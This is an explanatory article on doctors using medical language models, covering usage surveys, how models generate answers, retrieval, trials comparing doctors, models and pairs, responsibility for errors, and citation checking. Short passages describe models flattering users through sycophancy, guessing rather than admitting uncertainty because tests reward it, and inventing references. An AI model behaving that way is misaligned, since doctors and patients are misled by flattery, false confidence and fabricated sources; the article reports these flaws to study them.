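# Doctors and medical language models answering together, and who is responsible for the answer

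## What it means for a doctor and a language model to answer together

A language model is a program trained on text that writes answers. ChatGPT is the best-known example, and several companies now sell models built for medicine. Doctors use these programs to look up treatments, summarise patient records, check prescriptions, and draft notes and letters. A doctor and a model answer together when the model's output contributes to a decision about a patient and the doctor can still change or reject that output. Researchers want to know whether the pair does better than the doctor alone. Doctors, hospitals and courts also have to decide who is responsible when the answer is wrong.

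### How many doctors use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA), a national body for US doctors, has surveyed them about AI since 2023. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 doctors between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of these, 81 percent said they use AI in their work, up from 38 percent in 2023.

The 81 percent figure is somewhat high because it combines the 72 percent who picked at least one use from a list of 17 with another 9 percent who weren't sure what AI their practice offered. The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so it is fairer to compare 38 percent with 72 percent, which is still nearly double in three years. This comparison is also rough, because AMA lengthened the list of uses and began counting partly completed questionnaires. The answers are self-reported, AMA gives no response rate, and doctors interested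 in AI may be more likely to fill in a survey about it.

The commonest use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024. Thirty percent used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28 percent to document visits and billing codes, and 28 percent to summarise charts. Drafting replies to patients' messages stood at 19 percent and help with diagnosis at 17. (The survey covers AI of every kind, so some of that last group may be using software that reads images.)

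The AMA found that 88 percent of the same doctors were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills. Seventy percent were somewhat or very concerned about today's students and residents, and 28 percent were that concerned about themselves. That share rose to 35 percent among doctors with under ten years in practice.

Usage logs don't rely on self-report. In October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions with citations to the literature. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, the study covered 271 million queries from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. A third of doctors' queries concerned treatment and management, and only 14 percent concerned diagnosis. According to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية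 تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026), the treatment queries included dose changes. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors. The logs show what clinicians asked but not what they did next.

### How a model produces a medical answer

The program splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. Tokens with related meanings get similar vectors. The program then weighs which earlier tokens matter most for what comes next. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* illustrates this with the word "bank", whose meaning depends on whether a fisherman sits on it or a customer walks into it. The program uses these weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

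Truhn and Kather (2026) give a medical example in *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*. When a sentence about untreated prostate cancer breaks off at "the PSA level is" (PSA is a blood marker for the disease), the model assigns a higher probability to "elevated" than to "low". A long enough series of such predictions can produce a sound treatment recommendation. The program usually picks each token at random according to these probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

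The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which excludes anything journals and regulators publish after a cutoff date. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to give more helpful answers, typically using people's ratings of its output. A side effect of fine-tuning is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns researchers that sycophancy is most dangerous when they want criticism. The same applies to a doctor who asks a model to review a treatment plan.

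This procedure does not look up facts, so a model can hallucinate, meaning it can produce a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), working mostly at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* why false statements can still be fluent. Grammar recurs in every sentence of the training text, so the model learns it almost perfectly, but an isolated fact follows no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate after pre-training is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them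 wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should be more reliable on what a common drug does than on a drug interaction from a single case report, though the theorem is too simplified to give an error rate for either.

Fine-tuning removes many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the rest to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, guessing scores better only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

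OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's own models on a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but a doctor would surely prefer the other model. Newer models have since replaced both, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on the model.

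### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means fetching passages from documents and giving them to the model so that it can base its answer on them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Someone chooses the documents, such as guidelines, papers or a hospital's own protocols, and software splits them into passages and stores each as a vector. When a question arrives, the software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the question, and the model answers from the combined text. The model can then use information published after its training cutoff, and the doctor can check the answer against the passages.

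Whether it makes answers more accurate depends on what the search brings back. Vollmer and colleagues ran the favourable case. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, put 50 questions about mouth cancer to five models, with and without access to the German guideline from which they had drawn the questions. An automated judge that did not know which answers had used the guideline found hallucinated content in 42 percent of answers without it and 4 percent with it. Accuracy rose clearly in the three weaker models and little in the two strong ones. (The human experts who also rated the answers could tell the two kinds apart 98.5 percent of the time, so their ratings count for less.)

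Kim and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Eighteen medical experts examined the answers that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, two models that are now old, gave to 200 questions. The models retrieved passages from a broad collection that included research papers, textbooks and Wikipedia. Only 22 percent of the passages were relevant, and the models often based their answers on the irrelevant ones. Factual accuracy was up to 6 percent lower than without retrieval. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewording the query before the search reversed the loss on harder test questions.

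The two results are compatible. In the German study, the right passage was always in one 156-page document, and the search placed it among the top five passages for 92 percent of questions. In ordinary practice, the documents searched may not contain the passage a doctor needs. Truhn and Kather point out that even with the right passage, a model can apply a source beyond its scope or confuse two similar drug names. Patient records add a further risk, because a retrieved result can be genuine and relevant but out of date.

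### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the doctor asks and the model answers. For the CNN article *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots*, Ruprecht interviewed eight doctors and trainees who regularly use chatbots. They described using them to look up research and list possible diagnoses. The doctor decides what to ask and which details about the patient to include, and the answer can only be as good as that description. One resident told Ruprecht that the lists are most accurate when she includes every laboratory and imaging result.

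The doctor can also settle on a plan first and then have the model check it for problems, such as a drug interaction or a diagnosis the doctor hasn't considered. In a poll of 650 Russian doctors, reported in Sostav's *75% врачей в России используют ИИ в работе*, 66 percent described AI as a way to check their own judgement, and 59 percent had changed a decision at least once after consulting it. The poll did not establish whether the changes were improvements.

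When a model drafts visit notes, letters to insurers or replies to patients for a doctor to approve, the doctor starts from finished text. This is the clearest example of a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must review, change or approve a system's output before it takes effect. But the review may not be thorough. *Defining the Role of the Physician in the Digital and AI Era* (2026), prepared by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) for a meeting with the AMA, describes a family doctor responsible for 2,400 patients. An AI system sorts the inbox, drafts replies and flags patients for follow-up, and the doctor signs off on its recommendations without having personally assessed most of the flagged patients. The organisers asked attendees whether this was "delegation or abdication".

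The model does the largest share of the work when it questions the patient about symptoms and past illness and proposes a plan for the doctor to authorise. The doctor may then know the patient's story only through the model's summary, which doesn't show which questions the model never asked. In the Russian poll, 46 percent of doctors opposed letting a model talk to patients directly. Truhn and Kather expect hospitals to move in stages from drafting tools to systems that start work unprompted, such as one that suggests a new dose when a blood test shows failing kidneys. They want clinical judgement to stay with the clinician throughout.

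Arrangements differ in how much independent knowledge the doctor can use to check the model's output. That matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

### A wrong warfarin dose

The drug warfarin slows blood clotting. Too little leaves the patient at risk of a clot and too much at risk of bleeding, so doctors set the dose using a blood test that measures how long clotting takes. Suppose a doctor is reviewing a patient's dose with the help of a language model that retrieves results from the patient's record. The model retrieves a test result suggesting that the dose is too low and recommends raising it, but the result is old and no longer reflects how the patient's blood is clotting. The doctor agrees with the recommendation and raises the dose, and the patient bleeds after taking it.

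### Four senses of "responsible"

Asking who was responsible for the bleeding combines several questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the main senses of the word "responsible", and writers on AI have adopted his distinctions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) lists causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility, which includes having to answer for what one did. Doctors do much of that answering within the profession, to colleagues, an employer or a licensing board.

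The old test result, the model's advice and the doctor's agreement all helped cause the higher dose, and if any one of them had been different, the patient might not have bled. Identifying something as a cause does not by itself assign blame, and a computer program can be a cause just as a person can.

Somebody should have checked the date on the test. That task could have belonged to the doctor, the health organisation (the hospital, clinic or health system that chose the tool and put it into use) or the developer (the company that built or sold it). *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, mentions three ways that assigning tasks can fail: nobody has the task, two parties have it, or the person who has it was not told. Software can also have a task, such as displaying the date beside each result. But according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, software cannot bear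 a moral or legal duty, so if the model is given a task, some person or organisation still has the duty to make sure the model does it.

Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision, whether or not money is owed. The doctor in the warfarin case, for example, may have to explain the dose to a medical board even if the patient never makes a claim. DiMe reports broad agreement that the doctor has ultimate oversight of the patient's care, but open disagreement about what oversight means once AI is involved in more of the decisions.

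Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. In medicine it usually depends on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, but it can also fall on a party that did nothing wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* points to vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for another's act without having contributed to it, as an employer can for its staff. When the AMA asked US doctors to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI, 31 percent put clear liability rules first, and no other measure had a better average rank.

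## Deciding which questions need both the doctor and the model

The doctor in the warfarin case could have caught the model's mistake but agreed with it instead. Checking a model's answer takes a doctor's time, which is best spent on questions where the two together do better than either alone. Specialists in medical computing have long expected the combination to do better. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls this expectation the field's "fundamental theorem" and notes that recent results contradict it.

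To test it, researchers need to score three sets of answers to the same questions: those from a doctor alone, from the model alone, and from a doctor who can consult the model. Most researchers have used vignettes, which are written patient cases for testing clinical reasoning.

### Two trials with GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders, who did not know which doctors could use GPT-4, scored every part of the answer, so a doctor with the right diagnosis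 could still lose points for thin reasoning.

Doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors without it. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, so the trial gives little reason to think GPT-4 helped. When the researchers entered the cases into GPT-4 themselves, its answers scored 16 points higher than those of the doctors without it. That comparison is based on three runs of six cases, and its interval is wide, from 2 to 30 points.

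Part of the gap may be due to skill in writing prompts. The researchers had written and refined their prompt before using it. The doctors had received no training in prompting, and 16 of the 25 who got GPT-4 had never used it before or had used it less than once a month.

Goh's group got a better result for the pair on management questions, which involve choosing tests and treatments while weighing the risks and the patient's circumstances. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors answered such questions about five cases that unfolded in stages, as they would on a ward. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

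The scoring probably helped the doctors who used GPT-4. Graders gave credit for correct points and took nothing off for wrong ones, which favours long answers. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and adjusting for length cut the advantage to 3.7 points. Doctors with GPT-4 also spent almost two minutes longer on each case. A separate check found that 7.7 percent of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5 percent without it could have led to severe harm. GPT-4 seems to have helped doctors think of more good things to do without stopping them from proposing dangerous ones.

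Developers have replaced GPT-4 several times, so its scores are out of date, but doctors may have the same difficulty getting the best out of newer models.

### Trained doctors, a certified product and a stronger model

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, addressed the lack of training. All 60 doctors took a course on AI, including language models, before the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without a model. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. The doctors with the model scored 27.5 points higher (interval 22.8 to 32.2) and took about as long per case. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

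The researchers conclude that doctors need AI education. That may be true, but both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured how access to a model affected trained doctors. To measure the effect of the training, they would have needed a group that had the model but hadn't taken the course.

Prof. Valmed is a medical language model that has been legal to sell for clinical use in the European Union since March 2025. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial of it by Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues. In the trial, 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three patients from published case reports, either with Prof. Valmed or in their usual way. Both groups put the right diagnosis first in about a third of cases, and so did Prof. Valmed alone.

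The product made doctors faster, at 94 seconds a case instead of 206. Among doctors who used it, accuracy rose from 22 to 33 percent after they consulted it, while average confidence rose from 39 to 57 percent. Knitza's team saw signs of substantial over-reliance (accepting the model's advice when it is wrong) but little under-reliance (rejecting the advice when it is right). The study is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and it used only three cases, so each patient accounts for a third of every score.

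The strongest results for a model working alone come from a study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), o1-preview scored a median of 89 percent on management vignettes, against 41 percent for doctors with GPT-4 and 34 percent for doctors without it. Both figures for doctors match the medians in the 2025 management trial to the nearest percentage point, so Brodeur's team seems to have compared a newer model with that trial's doctors, none of whom had o1-preview to help them.

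Brodeur's team also used the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. From the notes made at triage, when staff first assess a patient, the model reached the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67 percent of cases, while two senior doctors did so in 55 and 50 percent. By the time of admission to hospital, when the record held more information, the model reached 82 percent, according to EMJ's *Advanced AI Language Model Outperforms Physicians in Reasoning Tasks*. The reviewers graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that doctors could not tell the model's lists from a colleague's, so bias for or against the machine is unlikely to explain the gap. But here too no doctor worked with the model, so the study doesn't show whether a pair would have done better or worse than 67 percent.

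### Why the results differ

Four of the trials measured all three scores:

| Trial | Doctor alone | Doctor with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, diagnosis | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
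| Prof. Valmed trial (MedPage Today), rheumatology diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

(The first row gives medians and the others averages. The 83 percent is the pair's score plus the reported difference.)

The rows use different measures, so comparing scores within a row is safer than comparing them between rows. In the rheumatology trial, 33 percent is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was ranked first, while 76 percent in the first row is a share of the points available for reasoning. The pair does not score above the model in any row.

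How much a doctor's answers improve with a model seems to depend largely on how far the model outscores the doctor working alone. The doctors in Pakistan scored about 40 points below their model without it, so almost any advice they took was likely to improve their answers. Prof. Valmed was no more accurate than doctors with their usual resources, so agreeing with it could not raise their scores by much. In Goh's diagnosis trial, though, the model scored well above the doctors, and they still gained almost nothing from using it.

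Training may explain the contrast with Pakistan, but the two trials also differed in year, country and how well the doctors did unaided. The type of task may matter too. A doctor can add a model's suggestion to a treatment plan without giving up anything already in it, and the management trial rewarded additions. But a doctor giving a final diagnosis has to choose between the model's answer and their own.

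### What a vignette leaves out

Before anyone reads a vignette, a person has talked to the patient, examined them and decided which findings to record. Goh and colleagues edited their cases so that telltale terms would not give the diagnosis away, for instance by replacing "livedo reticularis" with "purple, red, lacy rash". That makes the cases harder to diagnose, but somebody still had to look at the skin and notice the rash.

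The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026) describes a physician, Schwamm, who has learned to read subtle signs that doctors almost never write down and that a chatbot cannot collect itself. Brodeur's emergency cases came from real patients but have the same limitation, because the model saw only what staff had typed.

A model that has only a scan report also lacks the context it needs to choose a plan for the patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* gives the example of a two-centimetre lump found by chance in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. A lump of that size and position has a high chance of being cancer. For the same scan, the right plan might be to take a tissue sample at once if the patient is unlikely to come back, or to book one for later if the health system can be relied on to follow up. A patient who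 dislikes invasive procedures might have a PET scan first, and one with a short life expectancy might only need repeat imaging.

Vignettes also don't measure what happens to the patient afterwards, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better health. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* mentions a 2026 Kenyan trial in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

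### When the pair can beat the model

A little algebra helps to explain how a doctor who knows things the model doesn't can still lower its score. Suppose each question has one right answer, and the doctor either accepts the model's answer or rejects it and gives their own. Then define:

- *a*: the share of questions the model gets right
- *c*: how often the doctor accepts the model's advice when it is right
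- *w*: how often the doctor accepts it when it is wrong
- *d1*: the doctor's own accuracy on questions the model gets right
- *d2*: the doctor's own accuracy on questions the model gets wrong

When the model is right, the pair is right if the doctor accepts the advice, or if the doctor rejects it and gets there independently. When the model is wrong, the pair is right only if the doctor rejects the advice and knows better. This gives:

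pair accuracy = *a*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*d1*] + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*d2*

Subtracting *a*, the model's own accuracy, leaves the condition for the pair to win:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)*d2* > *a*(1 − *c*)(1 − *d1*)

The left side is the share of questions on which the doctor corrects the model. The right side is the share on which the doctor replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

This example uses illustrative numbers, not trial data: *a* = 0.90, *c* = 0.70, *w* = 0.50, *d1* = 0.75 and *d2* = 0.60. Out of 400 questions, the model gets 360 right and 40 wrong. The doctor rejects 108 of the right answers and gets a quarter of those questions, or 27, wrong. The doctor also rejects 20 of the wrong answers and knows the right one for 12 of them. The pair gets 345 questions right, or 86.25 percent, compared with 90 percent for the model alone and 73.5 percent for the doctor alone.

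Doctors using the model score almost 13 points higher than doctors working alone, but almost 4 points lower than the model alone. A hospital that compared only doctors with and without the tool would rightly call it a success for those doctors, but would miss that the model scores higher by itself.

In this example, catching more errors would not be enough for the pair to match the model, because when a model is usually right, the doctor sees many more right answers that could be rejected than wrong ones to catch. If the doctor rejected all 40 wrong answers, they would correct 24 of them but still lose 27 right ones, and the pair would reach 89.25 percent. To match the model while still accepting half of its errors, the doctor would have to accept about 87 percent of its right answers instead of 70 percent.

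If the model were weaker and the other rates stayed the same, the pair would tie with the model when the model was 80 percent accurate and do better than it below that. With a model that is 75 percent accurate, the doctor alone would score about 71 percent and the pair about 77, so a doctor can improve the answers of a model that is more accurate than they are. The improvement depends on the doctor being right where the model is wrong and being able to tell when that is so.

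A single model's accuracy also varies with the kind of question. According to epocrates, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first in 52 percent of 143 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while clinicians judged 87.5 percent of its choices of diagnostic test exactly right. The value of *a* for a whole product is therefore a poor guide to any particular question.

The formula simplifies a good deal. Doctors are more likely to reject advice when they already favour another answer, so their accuracy when they reject it may differ from their accuracy in general. A doctor and a model can also arrive at an answer in conversation that neither had at the start. The trials with three scores don't give separate values for *c* and *w*. To measure *w*, researchers have to plant errors in the advice and count how many the doctors accept.

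### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 *JAMA* published an opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that models already match or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do this work unsupervised in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

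*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports the view that a doctor who corrects the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance. The main support for this view is a 2024 analysis that combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but worsened them where the AI alone did better. One explanation offered for part of this effect is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion corresponds to a low *c* in the formula.

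Two of the authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and his son Neal is Curai's chief executive. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* describes Curai as an online company that treats patients with AI and keeps a team of doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases. Curai would presumably save money if the law let it operate with fewer doctors. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the physician Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He has a point, and the financial ties are a reason to examine the evidence more closely rather than ignore it.

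The AMA also has an interest, since it represents the doctors whose role is in question. Its chief executive, John Whyte, answered in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. According to TecnoAndroid, he also objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some do not support the conclusion. Emanuel responded that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the prediction concerns the next four years.

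That same week, the AMA and DiMe published a framework for the profession. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) accepts that technology will take over some tasks. It reserves for doctors the work of balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals.

If the AMA's position is that a doctor makes the answer more accurate, the four trials count against it, because no pair scored higher than its model. But the trials don't establish the viewpoint's claim either. The model was clearly ahead only in Goh's diagnosis trial and in Pakistan. In the management trial the pair scored 0.9 points lower, with an interval from 9 points lower to 7 points higher, and in the rheumatology trial the scores were equal. The result from the 106 experiments is an average over many kinds of work, and the arithmetic above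 allows exceptions whenever the doctor and the model make different mistakes. Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 medical studies in which some pairs, though fewer than half, evidently beat both the clinician and the AI.

Several other comparisons in the viewpoint are less favourable to AI than they look. In one, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 cases, while 20 doctors, who saw only 302 of those cases, did so in 16 percent. Neither result can be used to predict what a doctor would add in a clinic with the usual resources.

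The sharper disagreement is over whether AI needs a curated summary of the case. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often beat doctors when given curated facts. But he doubts that patients can supply those facts, because they usually don't know which details matter. He points to an Oxford study in which models did much worse with laypeople's descriptions than with vignettes. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes the full text of a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. One layperson turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache". The criticism is fair, though real patients leave out important details too.

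Emanuel and Baker-Butler's better evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned patients online and recommended treatment, and doctors who could see its recommendations then made their own. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations higher than the doctors'. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* examines what appears to be the same study and finds that it covered simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, in virtual urgent care. The system made no recommendation in 21 percent of cases because its confidence was too low, and the reviewers were not blinded. The doctors also may not have read the recommendations available to them.

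The viewpoint is therefore most convincing for common, well-described problems that a patient can explain in a chat, and much less convincing for problems that depend on an examination. A trial that scores diagnoses cannot resolve the disagreement about the value of human contact, because that disagreement is not really about accuracy. Wachter now accepts that AI will learn to pick out the relevant facts from a messy case, but he still expects patients to value many other things that doctors bring to a visit.

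### Sorting the questions

A doctor can ask what information the doctor and the model each have, how easily someone could check the answer, and how bad a mistake would be. None of the trials tested this way of sorting questions, but it follows from the formula.

The doctor is most needed when the answer depends on something that isn't in the record, such as how ill the patient looks, whether they will return for a scan or what risks they are willing to take. The model will be wrong more often on such questions, and the doctor is more likely to know why. The doctor can improve the model's answer by typing in the missing detail, but must first notice that it matters.

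Whether a doctor can tell good advice from bad depends on how easy the advice is to check. A doctor can confirm a claim about a drug interaction in a minute by reading the drug's official label, but may need several tests to check a claim that a rare disease is the most likely explanation for a set of symptoms. Until the results arrive, the doctor is weighing one opinion against another, and overruling a strong model on a hunch then may well make the answer less accurate.

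Whether the doctor's changes are worthwhile depends on how much harm they prevent and cause, not just on how many answers they correct or spoil. In the worked example, the doctor corrected 12 answers and spoiled 27. The changes still reduce total harm if the average correction prevents more than 2.25 times as much harm as the average spoiled answer causes. This could happen if the doctor mainly catches dangerous doses and mainly introduces harmless errors. But high stakes alone do not improve the doctor's judgement, so they are a reason to get more evidence before acting.

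| Kind of question | Example | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, easy to check | Which guideline covers a common condition? | The model, with the doctor opening the source if the answer will be used |
| High stakes, easy to check | Does a new antibiotic interact with warfarin? | Both, with the doctor confirming the claim before prescribing |
| High stakes, hard to check | What explains an unusual set of symptoms? | Both, with a test or a specialist to settle a disagreement |
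| Depends on an examination or the patient's wishes | Should this patient have a biopsy now? | The doctor and the patient, with the model listing options |

Some repetitive decisions may eventually need a doctor only to set limits. Hindustan Times describes UpDoc, a system that US regulators cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. Regular glucose readings make a bad dose fairly easy to spot.

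The warfarin question has high stakes and is easy to check. The doctor could have opened the test result, seen its date and ordered a new test before changing anything. They could also have asked the patient about missed tablets, new medicines and unusual bruising. The model would have had this information only if someone had written it down.

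## Searching medical literature, guidelines and patient records

Evidence-based medicine means basing treatment on the best available research. The AMA's *Reference Committee E* (2026), a set of reports for the association's June meeting, lists five steps for practicing it: ask a searchable question, find information, appraise it, apply it, and assess the care that follows. A language model with retrieval can find the information in seconds and do some of the appraising. The doctor still has to ask the right question and judge whether the answer fits the patient.

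### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic for bladder infections, to a patient who takes warfarin. If the doctor asks a model whether the two drugs interact, the correct answer is yes, because the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin, so blood takes longer to clot. But that answer doesn't settle what to do about the dose.

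Doctors learn to make a question more useful by naming the patient, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome (PICO). For example, the patient might be an adult on a steady dose of warfarin who is starting an antibiotic. The intervention is lowering the warfarin dose on the day the antibiotic starts, and the comparison is keeping the dose and repeating the clotting test a few days later. The outcome is bleeding. Without the comparison, the model may return plenty of evidence that the drug combination slows clotting but nothing on whether an early dose cut is better than close monitoring.

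The model and the doctor both have work to do at every step of the search:

| Step | What the model does | What the doctor decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the question | Turns the doctor's words into search terms | Which patient, options and outcome matter | The model answers an easier, related question |
| Retrieve | Fetches passages from a collection of documents | Whether that collection covers the question | The collection lacks the right document |
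| Rank | Orders passages, largely by similarity to the question | Which kinds of study deserve the most weight | A case report with matching words comes above a large trial |
| Read | Extracts findings from the top passages | Whether the people studied resemble the patient | The passage omits an exclusion given elsewhere in the paper |
| Combine | Writes one answer from several sources | How to treat disagreement between studies | Smooth prose hides the disagreement |
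| Cite | Attaches sources to statements | Which sources to open | The source does not support the statement |

The material a tool can retrieve depends partly on its developer's contracts with publishers. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the service whose usage logs appeared earlier, reports that by April 2026 the company had licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *JAMA* journals, the publisher Wiley, a US network that writes cancer guidelines, and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. It also reports that advertising pays for the service, so verified health professionals in Canada can use it free.

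A tool may also serve some countries better than others. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries looked up ten common conditions on OpenEvidence, giving their location each time. They rated about 88 percent of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, but answers to searches from the US matched management guidelines better. The clinicians were also the study's authors and produced only 80 ratings, so the percentages are rough. A doctor outside the US would be wise to check the national guideline too.

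Ranking search results is hard because the passage most similar to the question may not be the strongest evidence. Doctors usually picture evidence as a pyramid, with the study designs least open to bias at the top. The AMA's Council on Science and Public Health, in its report on AI tools, suggests that building such grades into the tools could help, but warns that every grading system has drawbacks and can put some study designs at a disadvantage. For example, researchers seldom randomise patients to a drug combination they believe is dangerous, so the best evidence of a harmful interaction may come from observing patients in ordinary care. A tool that always put randomised trials first could rank that evidence too low for doctors to notice.

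When the model combines its sources, a doctor can look for hidden disagreement by asking the question again. Jonathan Chen of Stanford told Ruprecht that asking the same question ten times will produce ten different answers. Differences in wording don't matter much, but if one answer recommends cutting the warfarin dose by 10 percent and another by 30, the doctor should not rely on either figure without reading the evidence behind it.

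### Four ways a citation can fail

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, because it does not support the claim, because newer evidence has replaced it, or because the model left out contrary evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is suitable for what the reader intends to do. A list of references often establishes at most that the sources exist.

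Invented sources are common when a model writes references from memory. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for exactly ten papers on each of ten topics in the intensive care of patients with brain injury or disease. They turned off web search and told the models not to invent any papers. Two specialists, who did not know which model wrote which list, looked up all 300 references. Fifty-five percent contained an error, and 28 percent did not exist. The share of invented references was 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 27 percent for GPT-5.3 and 50 percent for Grok-4.

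Asking for exactly ten papers may have raised these rates, since a model that could recall only six had to either list fewer than ten or make up four. One warning sign was a missing identifier, the number that leads to a paper's online record. Fifty-four percent of the invented references had none, compared with 26 percent of the rest. But three of the 85 invented references had a working identifier, so a working identifier does not prove that a reference is real.

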